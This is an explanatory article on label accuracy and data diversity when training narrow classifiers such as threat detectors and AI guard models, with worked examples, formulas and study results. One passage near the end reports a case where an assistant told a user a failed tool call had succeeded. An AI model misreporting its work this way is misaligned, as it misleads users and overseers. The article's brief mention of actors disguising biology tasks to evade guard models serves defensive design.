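# Label accuracy and data diversity in training narrow classifiers

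## Narrow classifiers, label noise and boundary cases

A narrow classifier is a machine-learning model fine-tuned to sort inputs into a few classes for one purpose. There are usually two classes, such as spam or not spam, fraud or not fraud, and a threat of violence or not. Online platforms run these models on posts and messages, and AI companies run them on conversations with chatbots. A narrow classifier that judges whether a language model's input or output is unsafe is called a guard model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one in daily use. It screens requests to Claude Fable 5, and when it detects a risky biology task, a less capable model answers instead.

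A narrow classifier learns from labelled examples. Label accuracy is the share of those examples that are labelled correctly. Data diversity is how fully the training set covers the range of inputs the classifier receives in use. Developers want both, but they have to divide their effort between them, and some common ways of improving one make the other worse.

### A classifier for threats

Suppose a messaging service wants to flag threats of violence. Three messages show the range of its problem:

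- "I'm coming to your flat tonight and I'm going to kill you." This is a plain threat.
- "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending." This is an idiom, and harmless.
- "Withdraw the complaint or your brother gets fitted for a wooden overcoat." A wooden overcoat is old slang for a coffin, so this is a real threat in unusual wording.

The service needs a written definition before anyone can label messages. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (Chen, Beland and colleagues, 2025) adapted one from the World Health Organization for a collection of 30,000 posts. A post counts as violent if it contains a threat or use of physical force that is highly likely to cause harm, including psychological harm. "I am going to kill you" therefore counts even when the sender lives on another continent. A news report of a shooting does not count, and neither does an ordinary user's call for one country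 to invade another, because that user cannot order an invasion.

Other definitions set different boundaries. Meta's *Violence and Incitement*, the policy that governs Facebook, covers coded threats only when there is both a sign of threat and a sign from the context, such as a complaint from the target. Under that rule, the overcoat message might stay up until the brother's family reported it. Some rules assign a fixed label to doubtful cases. *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (2020), a study of tweets, instructed annotators to code threats about sport as not dangerous and ambiguous one-word threats as dangerous. A label is right or wrong only relative to a definition, and the overcoat message is a threat by the definition that Chen and colleagues used.

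### Scores, thresholds and errors

To fine-tune a classifier, developers start with a language model already trained on text. They replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a score between 0 and 1, then adjust the model's weights on labelled examples to bring its scores closer to the labels. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) built a guard model this way in *Iris Content Guard*, with one score for each of 14 categories of harm.

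A formula called the loss measures the gap between score and label. The usual choice for two classes is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

Here *y* is the label (1 for a threat, 0 otherwise) and *s* is the score. A threat that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. A threat that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30, some 22 times as much, and so has a larger effect on the weights. A joke mislabelled as a threat has the same effect if it gets the same score. The label *y* can also be a fraction, called a soft label, such as two thirds when two of three annotators chose "threat".

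The service flags every input that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Ovalle and colleagues use 0.5 by default and advise teams to choose their own threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations. Inputs that score exactly at the threshold make up the decision boundary. Raising the threshold moves this boundary so that the classifier flags less, producing fewer false alarms but missing more threats. The learned boundary may differ from the line in the written definition. Anthropic at first set its biology classifier to block a wide safety margin of requests that were very likely benign. To narrow that margin, it then rewrote the rules, built new training data from them and retrained the classifier.

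Google's guide to classification metrics defines the standard measures of error using four counts: true positives (TP, threats flagged), false negatives (FN, threats missed), false positives (FP, harmless messages flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless messages left alone). To see how the measures differ, suppose a classifier is run on the 30,000 posts that Chen and colleagues labelled, of which 243 were violent. It catches 194 of the violent posts and wrongly flags 5% of the non-violent ones.

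| Measure | Formula | Value for the imagined classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 94.9% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 79.8% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 11.5% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.20 |

Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a program that never flagged anything would miss every threat and still reach 99.2%, well above the imagined classifier. Precision depends heavily on how rare threats are. On a test set with 243 threats and only 243 harmless posts, the same classifier would have a precision of about 94%, because it would raise only a dozen false alarms instead of 1,488. F1 is calculated partly from precision, so it also depends on how rare threats are, and it changes with the threshold.

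For these reasons many developers of guard models also report recall at a fixed false positive rate. They set the threshold so that a small share of harmless items, say 5%, scores above it, and measure the share of threats that also does. This suits a review team with a fixed number of hours. It also exposes a weakness that F1 can hide. Ovalle and colleagues point out that some models score almost every item near 0 or near 1, so raising the threshold to meet the limit loses many real violations along with the false alarms.

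### Random, one-sided and input-dependent noise

Label noise means labels that differ from those a careful expert would give by applying the written definition. How the errors are distributed matters as much as how many there are.

Random noise affects every example with the same probability, as a slip of the hand would. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) call it symmetric noise in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*. When one class is rare, even a low rate of noise can mean that most examples labeled as that class don't belong to it. If 5% of the labels on those 30,000 posts flipped at random, about 12 threats would be labeled "harmless" and about 1,488 harmless posts would be labeled "threat". About 87% of the posts labeled "threat" would then be harmless.

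One-sided noise affects a single class. It arises when an annotator looks for threats and marks the ones she finds. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) formally states the assumption that an example the annotator marked is positive with probability 1. The errors are all among the unmarked examples, where positives may go unrecognised, as *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling* (2018) describes. A service has this kind of noise if it takes its positives from confirmed user complaints and counts every unreported message as harmless.

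Input-dependent noise is more frequent on some kinds of input than on others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyse a version in which the probability of a flip peaks where the true class is most uncertain and falls away on either side. They consider this reasonable for human annotation, since people make more mistakes on harder items. Their general formula gives the probability that an input ends up with the label "threat":

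*q* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)

In it, *p* is the probability that the input is a threat, *a* is the probability that a threat gets the label "harmless", and *b* is the probability that a harmless input gets the label "threat". All three may vary from input to input.

A larger dataset can average out random noise, but not an error that most annotators share. In the formula, *p* is 1 for the plain threat, and 5% random noise makes *q* 0.95, so across many similar messages the large majority of labels are still right. For the overcoat message *p* is also 1, but if six in ten annotators do not know the slang and mark it harmless, *q* is 0.4. The more such messages the service collects and labels in the same way, the more firmly the model learns that they are harmless.

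A large training set still needs diversity. A few hundred threats that include slang, misspellings, historical allusions and polite conditional sentences may cover far more of what the service will receive than ten thousand copies of the plain threat with the names and addresses changed. The posts that Chen and colleagues labelled came in nearly equal numbers from three platforms, but the threats differed greatly between them. About 65% of the violent posts on Parler, a right-wing microblogging site, were political, compared with under 3% on a forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Only 12 of the 9,973 posts from Reddit were violent, so a model trained on this dataset would have only 12 examples of what threats on Reddit look like.

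### Why an example looks uncertain

Suppose the service trains its classifier and then finds a message with a high loss, meaning that its score is either far from its label or near the threshold. The high loss could have several causes, and each calls for a different response.

The label may be wrong. If a tired annotator marked the joke about the ending as a threat, the service should correct the label or drop the example.

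The input may also be a boundary case, close to the line between the classes. "Someone should teach that referee a lesson" could mean a beating or a stern letter, and careful readers might split evenly. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, suggest calling an example mislabelled only if its label has a true probability, given the input, below some chosen threshold. On that definition, neither label for the referee message is an error. Other boundary cases are easy for a reader to label. For example, changing "spoil the ending" to "testify" turns the joke into a threat. Such pairs show a model where the line is, because the two sentences are similar but fall on opposite sides of it.

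The remaining possibility is a rare case, an input unlike most of the training set, whether or not its correct label is obvious. The overcoat message is an example. The training set needs more messages like it, and removing it would worsen the shortage.

George and colleagues explain why the data alone are often not enough to distinguish these explanations. Where examples are dense and nearly all share one class, a label that differs from the rest is probably an error. Where they are dense and evenly mixed, no label stands out as wrong. Where they are sparse and the labels conflict, the cause could be a nearby boundary, a real mixture of classes, a mistake or a correct label on an unusual input. Brodley and Friedl had already warned in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999) that a correctly labelled exception to a general rule can look mislabelled, and that a method for removing errors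 should avoid discarding it.

A hard example is a correctly labelled one that the model learns late or predicts with low confidence because it is a boundary case, a rare case or both. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, note that hard and wrongly labelled examples both show high loss, low confidence and late learning. These signs alone therefore don't distinguish the two.

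### What "confidence" refers to

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "confidence", which people use for quantities with different owners.

Chen and colleagues had three people label every post and used the majority label. The annotators disagreed on 676 posts, nearly three times the number that ended up labeled "violent". They disagreed about implied threats, the likelihood of harm, offensive language that stopped short of a threat, and jokes. Disagreement among annotators can reflect real doubt about the definition, but it can also mean that only one annotator knew a piece of slang.

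Many teams now use large language models to produce some or all of their labels. Ovalle and colleagues used a jury of models to label 60,361 records and a larger "teacher" model to supply probabilities for another 106,978. A teacher's probability of 0.97 measures the teacher's certainty, which may be high because the case is easy or because the teacher is consistently wrong about cases of that kind.

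The last kind of certainty is that of the trained classifier. Forouzesh and Thiran define it as the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts, so with two classes, a score of 0.08 means 92% confidence in "harmless". This confidence depends on the training data, so it is likely to be low, or high but misplaced, on kinds of input missing from the training set.

These quantities can differ for a single message. An expert in witness intimidation would be certain that the overcoat message is a threat. Three ordinary annotators might vote two to one for "harmless". A large labelling model that had seen the slang in its training data might give "threat" a probability of 0.95, while a small classifier trained on plainly worded threats might give it 0.35.

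How ambiguous a message is does not determine how much it matters for safety. The referee message is ambiguous but matters little, while the overcoat message matters a great deal and is clear to someone who knows the phrase. Chen and colleagues report that their models often missed euphemisms, coded language and historical allusions such as references to guillotines, some of which might be obvious to a human moderator. Clear cases can also cause false alarms. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, examined posts about abortion that used violent words without threatening anyone and that Meta had wrongly treated as violations. It found none of the cases ambiguous. Unusual inputs also matter for a guard model because some people produce them on purpose. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research.

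### Why accuracy and diversity compete

The most obvious reason for a trade-off between label accuracy and data diversity is money. Chen and colleagues collected three judgements on each of 30,000 posts, which included 243 threats. With one judgement per post, the same 90,000 judgements would have covered 90,000 posts and, at the same rate of violence, about 729 threats. Those threats would have been more varied, but the labels would have been less reliable because there would have been no second judgement to catch mistakes. The choice is harder when labelling requires an expert. George and colleagues give fraud detection and cyber security as fields where a correct label can require a long investigation by a scarce specialist.

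Generating examples artificially costs less, but more varied examples then tend to have less accurate labels. If a language model is asked for fifty new versions of the plain threat and stays close to the original, it will produce near-copies with the right label. With more freedom, it may produce "You'll be sorry you did that", which could be a threat or a prediction of remorse but still carries the original sentence's label.

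Clearer rules can ease the conflict, since they reduce annotators' mistakes and show which kinds of input the training set lacks. Filters tend to worsen it. Confidence filtering drops training examples whose labels score low on annotator agreement, a labelling model's certainty or the trained model's own certainty. This raises label accuracy when the low scores come from wrong labels, but boundary cases and rare cases also score low. Song and colleagues describe "over-cleaning", the removal of correctly labelled examples along with mislabelled ones, as a recurring fault of data-cleaning methods. A confidence filter could delete both the mislabelled joke and the overcoat threat.

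## Measuring label noise and estimating its damage

Before the messaging service spends money on cleaner labels, it needs to know how many of its labels are wrong and how much those errors harm the classifier. Experts can estimate the error rate by relabelling part of the training set. Estimating the harm takes algebra and experimental evidence, because a 20% error rate can be nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on which examples are mislabelled.

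### Auditing the labels

The experts should work from the written definition and should not see the existing labels, which might sway them. Two of them label each message separately and then resolve any disagreements. If the definition doesn't determine a message's label, they record that instead of choosing one, since the definition needs to be clearer. The error rate is the share of the remaining messages on which the experts' label differs from the existing one.

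In the basic audit, experts check a random sample of the labels. If they find 20 wrong labels in 500 messages, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 6.1%. Automatic estimates are cheaper, but checking their accuracy requires expert labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) derives such an estimate from a trained model and its training set.

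An overall error rate is a poor guide to errors in a rare class. Chen, Beland and colleagues labelled 30,000 posts, 243 of them as violent, so a random sample of 500 would include only about four of the 243. It is better to relabel all 243 and draw a separate random sample from the rest. If experts confirmed 219 of the 243 and found three threats among 1,000 posts labelled "harmless", that 0.3% error rate would imply about 89 missed threats across all 29,757 such posts. The annotators would then have missed 29% of an estimated 308 threats. This estimate is very uncertain, since three finds in 1,000 are consistent with anything from about 18 to 260 missed threats.

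Experts find more errors for the same effort if they also relabel the 676 posts on which the annotators disagreed. Suppose that 80 of 400 disputed posts turn out to have wrong labels, against 2 of 400 unanimous ones. Pooling the samples would suggest an error rate of 10%, which is far too high because disputed posts make up only 2% of the dataset. The service has to apply each rate to its own group. 20% of 676 is about 135 errors and 0.5% of 29,324 is about 147, which makes 282 errors, or 0.9% of the dataset. More than half of these errors are in posts on which all three annotators agreed, so an audit of disputed posts alone would miss them.

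The results should therefore give separate error rates for each class and for disputed and undisputed items. Published audits of safety datasets seldom report this much detail. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents using tools, does report errors by direction. After automatic filtering, five reviewers checked the whole collection and changed five verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. They also made 165 corrections to the finer labels, which give the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. A developer could trust the dataset more for training a model that classifies records as safe or unsafe than for training one that identifies the kind of harm.

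Other audits check only the items where a model and a label conflict. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system that judges text against a written policy, examined such conflicts in public benchmarks and found responses labeled "safe" that broke the policy, including one that recommended cinnamon and raw egg for diabetes. This kind of search finds real errors, but it can't yield an error rate for the dataset, because it misses every item on which the model and the annotators made the same mistake and concentrates on items where mistakes are common. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that image test items that researchers selected because models failed on them have an unusually high rate of label errors.

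### What repeated labelling can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable annotators is to ask several and take the majority. Suppose that each of three annotators is right with probability *r*, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

*r*³ + 3*r*²(1 − *r*)

With annotators who are 80% accurate, this gives 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the error rate falls by almost half, from 20% to 10.4%. With annotators who are 60% accurate, it gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, a gain of 4.8 points for three times the price. When annotators are less than 50% accurate, a majority vote is less accurate than a single annotator. If four in ten annotators recognise "a wooden overcoat" as a threat, a majority of three gets it right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of five 31.7%.

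Majority voting helps less on real datasets because they mix easy and hard messages. Suppose annotators are 90% accurate on two thirds of the messages and 60% accurate on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 80%, but the majority label is right 86.4% of the time, instead of the 89.6% expected if all messages were equally hard. Voting also raises the hard third's share of the errors from 67% to 86%, because it corrects more of the errors on easy messages. The remaining noise therefore depends more strongly on the input.

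All of this assumes that annotators err independently. If a guideline is misleading, or nobody on the team knows the slang, three annotators give the same wrong answer. The second and third votes then add no information, but the agreement looks like certainty. Even with independent errors, three annotators who each have a 40% chance of recognising the overcoat threat will unanimously call it harmless 21.6% of the time.

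Shared errors are a particular worry when language models supply the labels. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) studied a text classifier whose training data came entirely from one large language model. The model wrote messages to fit a given answer, then was given each message without the answer and chose an answer itself. Only messages for which the two answers matched stayed in the dataset. Khan and Misri point out that this check cannot remove an error that the model makes both times.

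They also had a model from a different family label 1,065 held-out messages, and its labels differed from the existing ones on 3.5% of them. This disagreement rate takes little effort to measure and can warn of label noise, but it is not an error rate, because either model may be wrong where they differ and both may be wrong where they agree.

### Random noise keeps the boundary and weakens the signal

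Once the service has error rates, it can work out what they do to an ideal classifier with unlimited data. The formula from the previous section, *q* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*), turns the probability *p* that an input is a threat into the probability *q* that it gets that label. Random noise flips threats and harmless messages at the same rate *e*, so *a* = *b* = *e*, and the formula becomes:

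*q* = (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*

At *p* = 0.5 this gives *q* = 0.5 whatever the noise rate, and inputs above or below one half stay on their own side, so the boundary does not move. All other probabilities move closer to 0.5, because *q* − 0.5 = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − 0.5). The difference that the classifier has to detect shrinks to 1 − 2*e* times its original size.

The random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many examples. The data needed therefore grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

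| Noise rate *e* | Observed probability when *p* = 0.9 | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 25 |

The same reasoning applies to choosing between classifiers. A classifier with true error rate *R* disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*R*, so the classifier with the fewest true errors also has the fewest expected disagreements. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) treats this result as central to the theory. But noise shrinks the gap between two classifiers' disagreement rates by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. To tell apart two classifiers that differ by two points in true error, the service has to estimate each disagreement rate to within half the remaining gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays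 from its expected value, 95% confidence requires about 18,400 examples with clean labels, 51,200 at 20% noise and 461,000 at 40%.

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that no learning algorithm can avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2*e*)² in the worst case, even if it receives its examples as quantum states.

The noise leaves the boundary unchanged only at *p* = 0.5, but many services set their threshold elsewhere. Under 20% random noise, even a message that is certainly a threat has a *q* of 0.8, so a model that reproduced these probabilities exactly would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.9. The model would still rank the messages correctly, so the service can fix this by resetting the threshold on a small sample with clean labels.

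### One-sided noise moves the boundary

Now suppose that annotators never mark a harmless message as a threat but miss 30% of the threats, about the rate in the imagined audit. Then *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0, so *q* = 0.7*p*. The observed probability reaches one half only when *p* = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A message with a 60% chance of being a threat has a *q* of 0.42, so it falls on the harmless side, and adding more data labeled the same way does not change that.

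An audit can repair the shifted boundary if annotators miss every kind of threat equally often. The classifier then still ranks messages in the same order, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 restores the correct boundary.

That condition often fails. Users may report plain threats and overlook coded ones. Suppose they miss 60% of threats like the overcoat message but only 10% of threats in ordinary wording. The overcoat message, which is certainly a threat, then has a *q* of 0.40. A plainly worded remark with an even chance of being a threat has a *q* of 0.45, so it ranks above the overcoat message. No single threshold can fix this ranking. The service needs correct labels for messages like the overcoat one.

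### Experiments with random errors

The best-known evidence that neural networks tolerate label noise comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. Networks also tolerated wrong labels that favoured easily confused classes, as long as the correct label remained at least slightly more common than any other.

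The experiment's design explains much of this. Adding noise never reduced the number of correct labels, whereas a service with a fixed number of messages loses a correct label with every error. The networks also needed more correct labels as the noise increased. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. This fivefold increase is close to what the theory predicts. When only one label in 1 + *k* is informative, the total data needed grow as (1 + *k*)², so the number of correct labels needed grows as 1 + *k*. Going from ten to fifty random labels per correct one should therefore multiply that number by 51/11, or about 4.6.

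A narrow classifier with two classes can tolerate less label noise than these networks could, because every error supports the same wrong answer. With ten classes, random errors are spread over nine wrong answers, so a single wrong answer rarely outnumbers the right one.

Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested the two-class case on language models. They fine-tuned three models to classify reviews as positive or negative, flipped a share of the training labels and measured accuracy on clean test data. For comparison, they kept the labels correct and added typing errors to the reviews.

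| Model | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Typing errors, 40% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 94.1% |

The drop steepens at 40%, which fits the jump from needing 6.3 times as much data to needing 25 times as much. Llama-2 scored higher at 30% than with clean labels, which suggests that differences of a few points may be chance. Typing errors in the input did these models almost no harm when the labels were correct, which is encouraging for anyone weighing accuracy against diversity.

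Khan and Misri ran a similar test on a different kind of model. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-large, a text encoder with about 395 million parameters, on 2,818 messages such as support tickets, each with a question and a list of possible answers. With clean labels it scored 86.9%. Random errors in 10% of the labels made no detectable difference, though a single run could not rule out a loss of up to 1.7 points. Errors in 20% of the labels lowered the score by 3.4 points, and errors in 40% lowered it by 8.7.

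Khan and Misri also converted the losses into equivalent numbers of clean examples. With 20% random noise, the full dataset did as well as about 1,098 clean examples would have, so each noisy example was worth 0.39 of a clean one. In a dataset half the size, it was worth 0.34. The formula for two classes gives (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. The match is partly luck, because most of the questions had three or more possible answers, for which the theory predicts a smaller loss. They trust only the order of magnitude of their estimates.

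The model's probabilities also shrank towards the middle. With clean labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points higher than its accuracy. With 20% random noise it was 12.3 points lower, and with 40% it was 24.3 points lower. Part of the drop in confidence came from adjusting the model's confidence on a sample that contained wrong labels, as a service would if it had no clean ones.

### Errors that depend on the input

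People and labelling rules do not make errors at random. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) studied more realistic errors under controlled conditions by training a varied pool of image classifiers on half of a dataset and having them label the other half. The classifiers made most of their mistakes on hard images, as people do. Gu and colleagues compared the simulated labels with human labels for a set of photographs, each labelled about 50 times, after adjusting the human error rates to match. At every noise level, the simulated labels were modestly closer to the human ones than random flips were.

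When Gu and colleagues trained new models on the simulated labels, accuracy fell more on easier tasks. As noise rose, it fell faster for telling cats from dogs (97.8% accuracy with clean labels) than for detecting cancer in tissue images (87.7%). Three tasks with 20 classes each showed the same pattern. Gu and colleagues suggest that in a hard task the classes already overlap, so some wrong labels make little difference, while in an easy task a wrong label puts an example deep inside the other class. The pattern may also arise partly because a model that scores 55% with clean labels has fewer points to lose than one that scores 80%.

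Errors on hard examples may still do more damage than errors on easy ones. Gu and colleagues compared simulated errors with random ones on the same tasks and at the same error rates, and the simulated errors did more damage in both two-class tasks. They attribute this to wrong labels on examples near the boundary, which carry the information about where it lies. With 100 classes the result reversed, because the simulated errors mostly confused similar classes, such as two kinds of mammal. Narrow classifiers usually have two classes, so the two-class result is the relevant one. Noise also did more harm when one class was much rarer than the other, as threats are.

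Khan and Misri's experiment supports the same conclusion for text. They replaced 20% of the labels with the wrong answer that a cleanly trained model rated most likely. Compared with flipping labels at random, this increased the drop in performance from 3.4 points to 7.4 and reduced the value of each example from 0.39 of a clean one to 0.16. The noise first caused errors on the harder messages, those that the clean model had classified correctly but with the least confidence.

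A service can use such a test to estimate how much its own label errors reduce accuracy. It adds more errors of the kind that its audit found, retrains the classifier, measures the loss on clean test data and scales the result down. Khan and Misri did this for the 3.5% disagreement rate between their two labelling models. The disagreements would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points if they were random errors, and by about 1.3 points if they all fell on the most tempting wrong answer. They leaned towards the second pattern, with 16 of 33 naming the tempting answer, compared with about nine expected by chance. These figures rest on single runs. The test messages also came from the same language model as the training messages, and real users' messages would vary more.

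### When the validation labels are wrong too

Developers usually guard against overfitting with early stopping. They periodically test the model on a validation set, a sample held out of training, and keep the version that scores best. In *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, Zhu (2025) showed that whether this works with noisy labels depends on the kind of noise.

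Zhu first fine-tuned BERT, an older text encoder, on news articles from four topics with random errors in the labels. Accuracy on clean test data rose quickly, peaked, then fell as the model began to memorise the wrong labels. Stopping training at the peak limited the drop in accuracy to about 10%, even when 70% of the labels were wrong. This worked only because there were four topics, so the correct label was still the most common one for each topic's articles, at 30% compared with about 23% for each wrong label. With two classes, 70% noise would have made the wrong label more common than the right one, and the model would have learned to predict the wrong class.

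The validation labels in this experiment were as noisy as the training labels, but they were still enough to identify the peak, which the ordering result explains. In a two-class task with 20% random noise, a version of a model with 90% true accuracy would still score higher on the noisy validation set than a version with 80%, at 74% compared with 68%.

Zhu then studied labels produced by simple rules. In two datasets of news headlines in the Nigerian languages Hausa and Yorùbá, a rule might assign the topic "Africa" to any headline containing the name of an African country or capital. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 35% compared with training on clean labels, a much larger loss than 70% random noise had caused on the English articles.

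A labelling rule makes the same mistake every time, so the model can learn the mistake as easily as the correct label. Zhu measured this by comparing the loss on each training example when training stopped. With random noise, a wrongly labelled example had a higher loss than a correctly labelled one about 96% of the time. With rule-based labels, the figure was 77% for Yorùbá and 65% for Hausa, where 50% would mean no difference. Training methods designed for noisy labels improved on plain fine-tuning by less than 1.5 points on the rule-based labels.

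Rule-based labels also make a validation set misleading. If the same rule labels the training and validation sets, a model that copies the rule perfectly gets a perfect score. Zhu confirmed the problem by testing five training methods on eight English datasets with weak labels, meaning cheap labels of limited accuracy. When Zhu used a clean validation set to choose the settings and stopping point, all five methods beat the weak labels. With a weakly labelled validation set, they barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with random settings.

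The clean set can be small, since about 30 examples per class were enough in most cases and more added little. Training directly on those examples was often a better use of them. With ten clean examples per class, a light form of fine-tuning on those alone beat one of the strongest weak-label methods on three of four text classification tasks, though the weak-label method was still ahead with five. Fine-tuning on the weak labels and then on the clean ones did about as well as more elaborate methods.

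These findings matter for safety classifiers because many of their training labels come from rules. *Protect* (2025), which presents a set of guard models for businesses, describes keyword-based labels as common in public safety datasets and blames them for high rates of false alarms and misses. A rule that marks every message containing "kill" as a threat would mislabel both the joke about the ending and the overcoat message, and a model would score higher on a validation set labelled by that rule if it repeated both mistakes.

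Thirty clean examples per class can keep a model from copying a rule, but they cannot represent every kind of threat. If coded threats make up 1% of all threats, a random sample of 30 threats has only about a one in four chance of including one. The service would have to look for coded threats and add them to its clean set.

### Noise from before fine-tuning

Some label noise reaches a narrow classifier through the pre-trained model it is built on. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pre-trained image models with random errors in 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels or captions. They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its outputs for each of a range of new tasks. On 14 datasets, the test images resembled the classifier's training images. In the other tests, the images differed in kind,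 such as sketches for a classifier trained on photographs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that 5% or 10% noise in pre-training slightly improved accuracy on familiar kinds of image, and only higher rates reduced it. Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds fell from the first 5% and kept falling as noise increased. They traced both effects to the models' internal representations. Noise spread information over more dimensions, which helped separate familiar classes when the noise was low, but it also weakened the dominant patterns that carry over to new kinds of input. In *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2024), they found the same difference with larger models, other types of noise and other fine-tuning methods.

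The figures do not transfer directly to a threat classifier, because the experiments used images and studied noise in pre-training rather than in fine-tuning labels. The split still matters for measurement, because a service that compared two pre-trained models only on messages like those in its training set could choose the one that copes worse with new slang, and auditing its own labels would not reveal the mistake.

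## Widening the range of training inputs

Correct labels do little to help a classifier handle kinds of input that its training set leaves out. The messaging service has to decide which differences between messages matter, find the kinds of message its training set lacks, and collect examples of them. It also needs a way to tell whether any improvement came from the added variety, because new examples also make the training set larger.

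### Planning coverage

A coverage plan starts with a list of the ways in which inputs differ. For the messaging service, it might look like this:

| Dimension | Kinds to cover |
|---|---|
| Topic | debts, separations, politics, school, court cases |
| Wording | plain, slang, euphemism, misspelling, polite conditional |
| Language | every language users write in, and mixtures of them |
| Format | single message, reply in a thread, group chat, image caption, voice transcript |
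| Length | from two words to a long letter with the threat in its last line |
| Intent | threatening, joking, quoting a film, reporting a threat, asking for help |

The last row matters for false alarms because a report of a threat can contain the same words as the threat itself, as when a woman writes "he said he'd kill me if I left."

Format needs a finer breakdown when the classifier monitors AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) divides format by what the classifier has to judge (a request, a reply, a whole dialogue or an agent's behaviour), how many turns and agents take part, how much context the classifier receives, whether a written policy comes with the input, and how the software lays out the text. The paper also warns that a new combination of familiar elements can make an input unfamiliar.

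Six dimensions with five kinds each give 15,625 combinations, which is too many to cover. But there are only 375 pairs of kinds from different dimensions, such as slang in a voice transcript, and each message covers 15 of them. A sensible plan is to cover every kind first, then as many of the plausible pairs as the budget allows.

To find the gaps, the service can sort samples of its traffic and training set into the same kinds of message and compare each kind's share of the two samples. Random samples can miss rare kinds here too. If 1,000 random messages include no threats in slang, such threats could still make up 0.3% of traffic, or 3,000 messages a day on a service that carries a million. The service is more likely to find them by reviewing complaints and appeals and by asking people who know a particular community.

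A classifier's confidence is an unreliable guide to what its training data lacks. Pham and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Every public guard model they tested had a gap of more than 30 points on at least one of three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies.

An out-of-distribution detector addresses the problem more directly, by measuring how far an input lies from the training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds that need little compute. One uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the words of a new one. The other uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the guard model's internal representation of a conversation lies from its representations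 of the safe training conversations, relative to how spread out those are. Perplexity worked well on flattery, where many words are unusual, and badly on long, ordinary conversations that contained one false statement.

These detectors also flag safe inputs that are unlike their training data. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the training data. A guard model combined with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them. After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the combination flagged 7.6%, and its average recall on unsafe conversations stayed the same. Some gaps in training data therefore take few examples to close, though a classifier may need more than 20 to learn a new kind of input.

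Each gap needs examples of both classes. If all the voice transcripts in the training set are harmless, the classifier may learn to label all voice transcripts harmless. Feng and colleagues describe this mistake in a guard model whose training data contained only successful tool calls, all labelled safe. When a tool call failed and the assistant told the user it had succeeded, the guard model labelled the conversation safe. Real messages can fill some gaps, and people or language models can write examples for others.

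### When a kind of input appears only once

Even a well-planned training set will contain some kinds of input only once or twice. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued mathematically that a model may need to fit these rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy.

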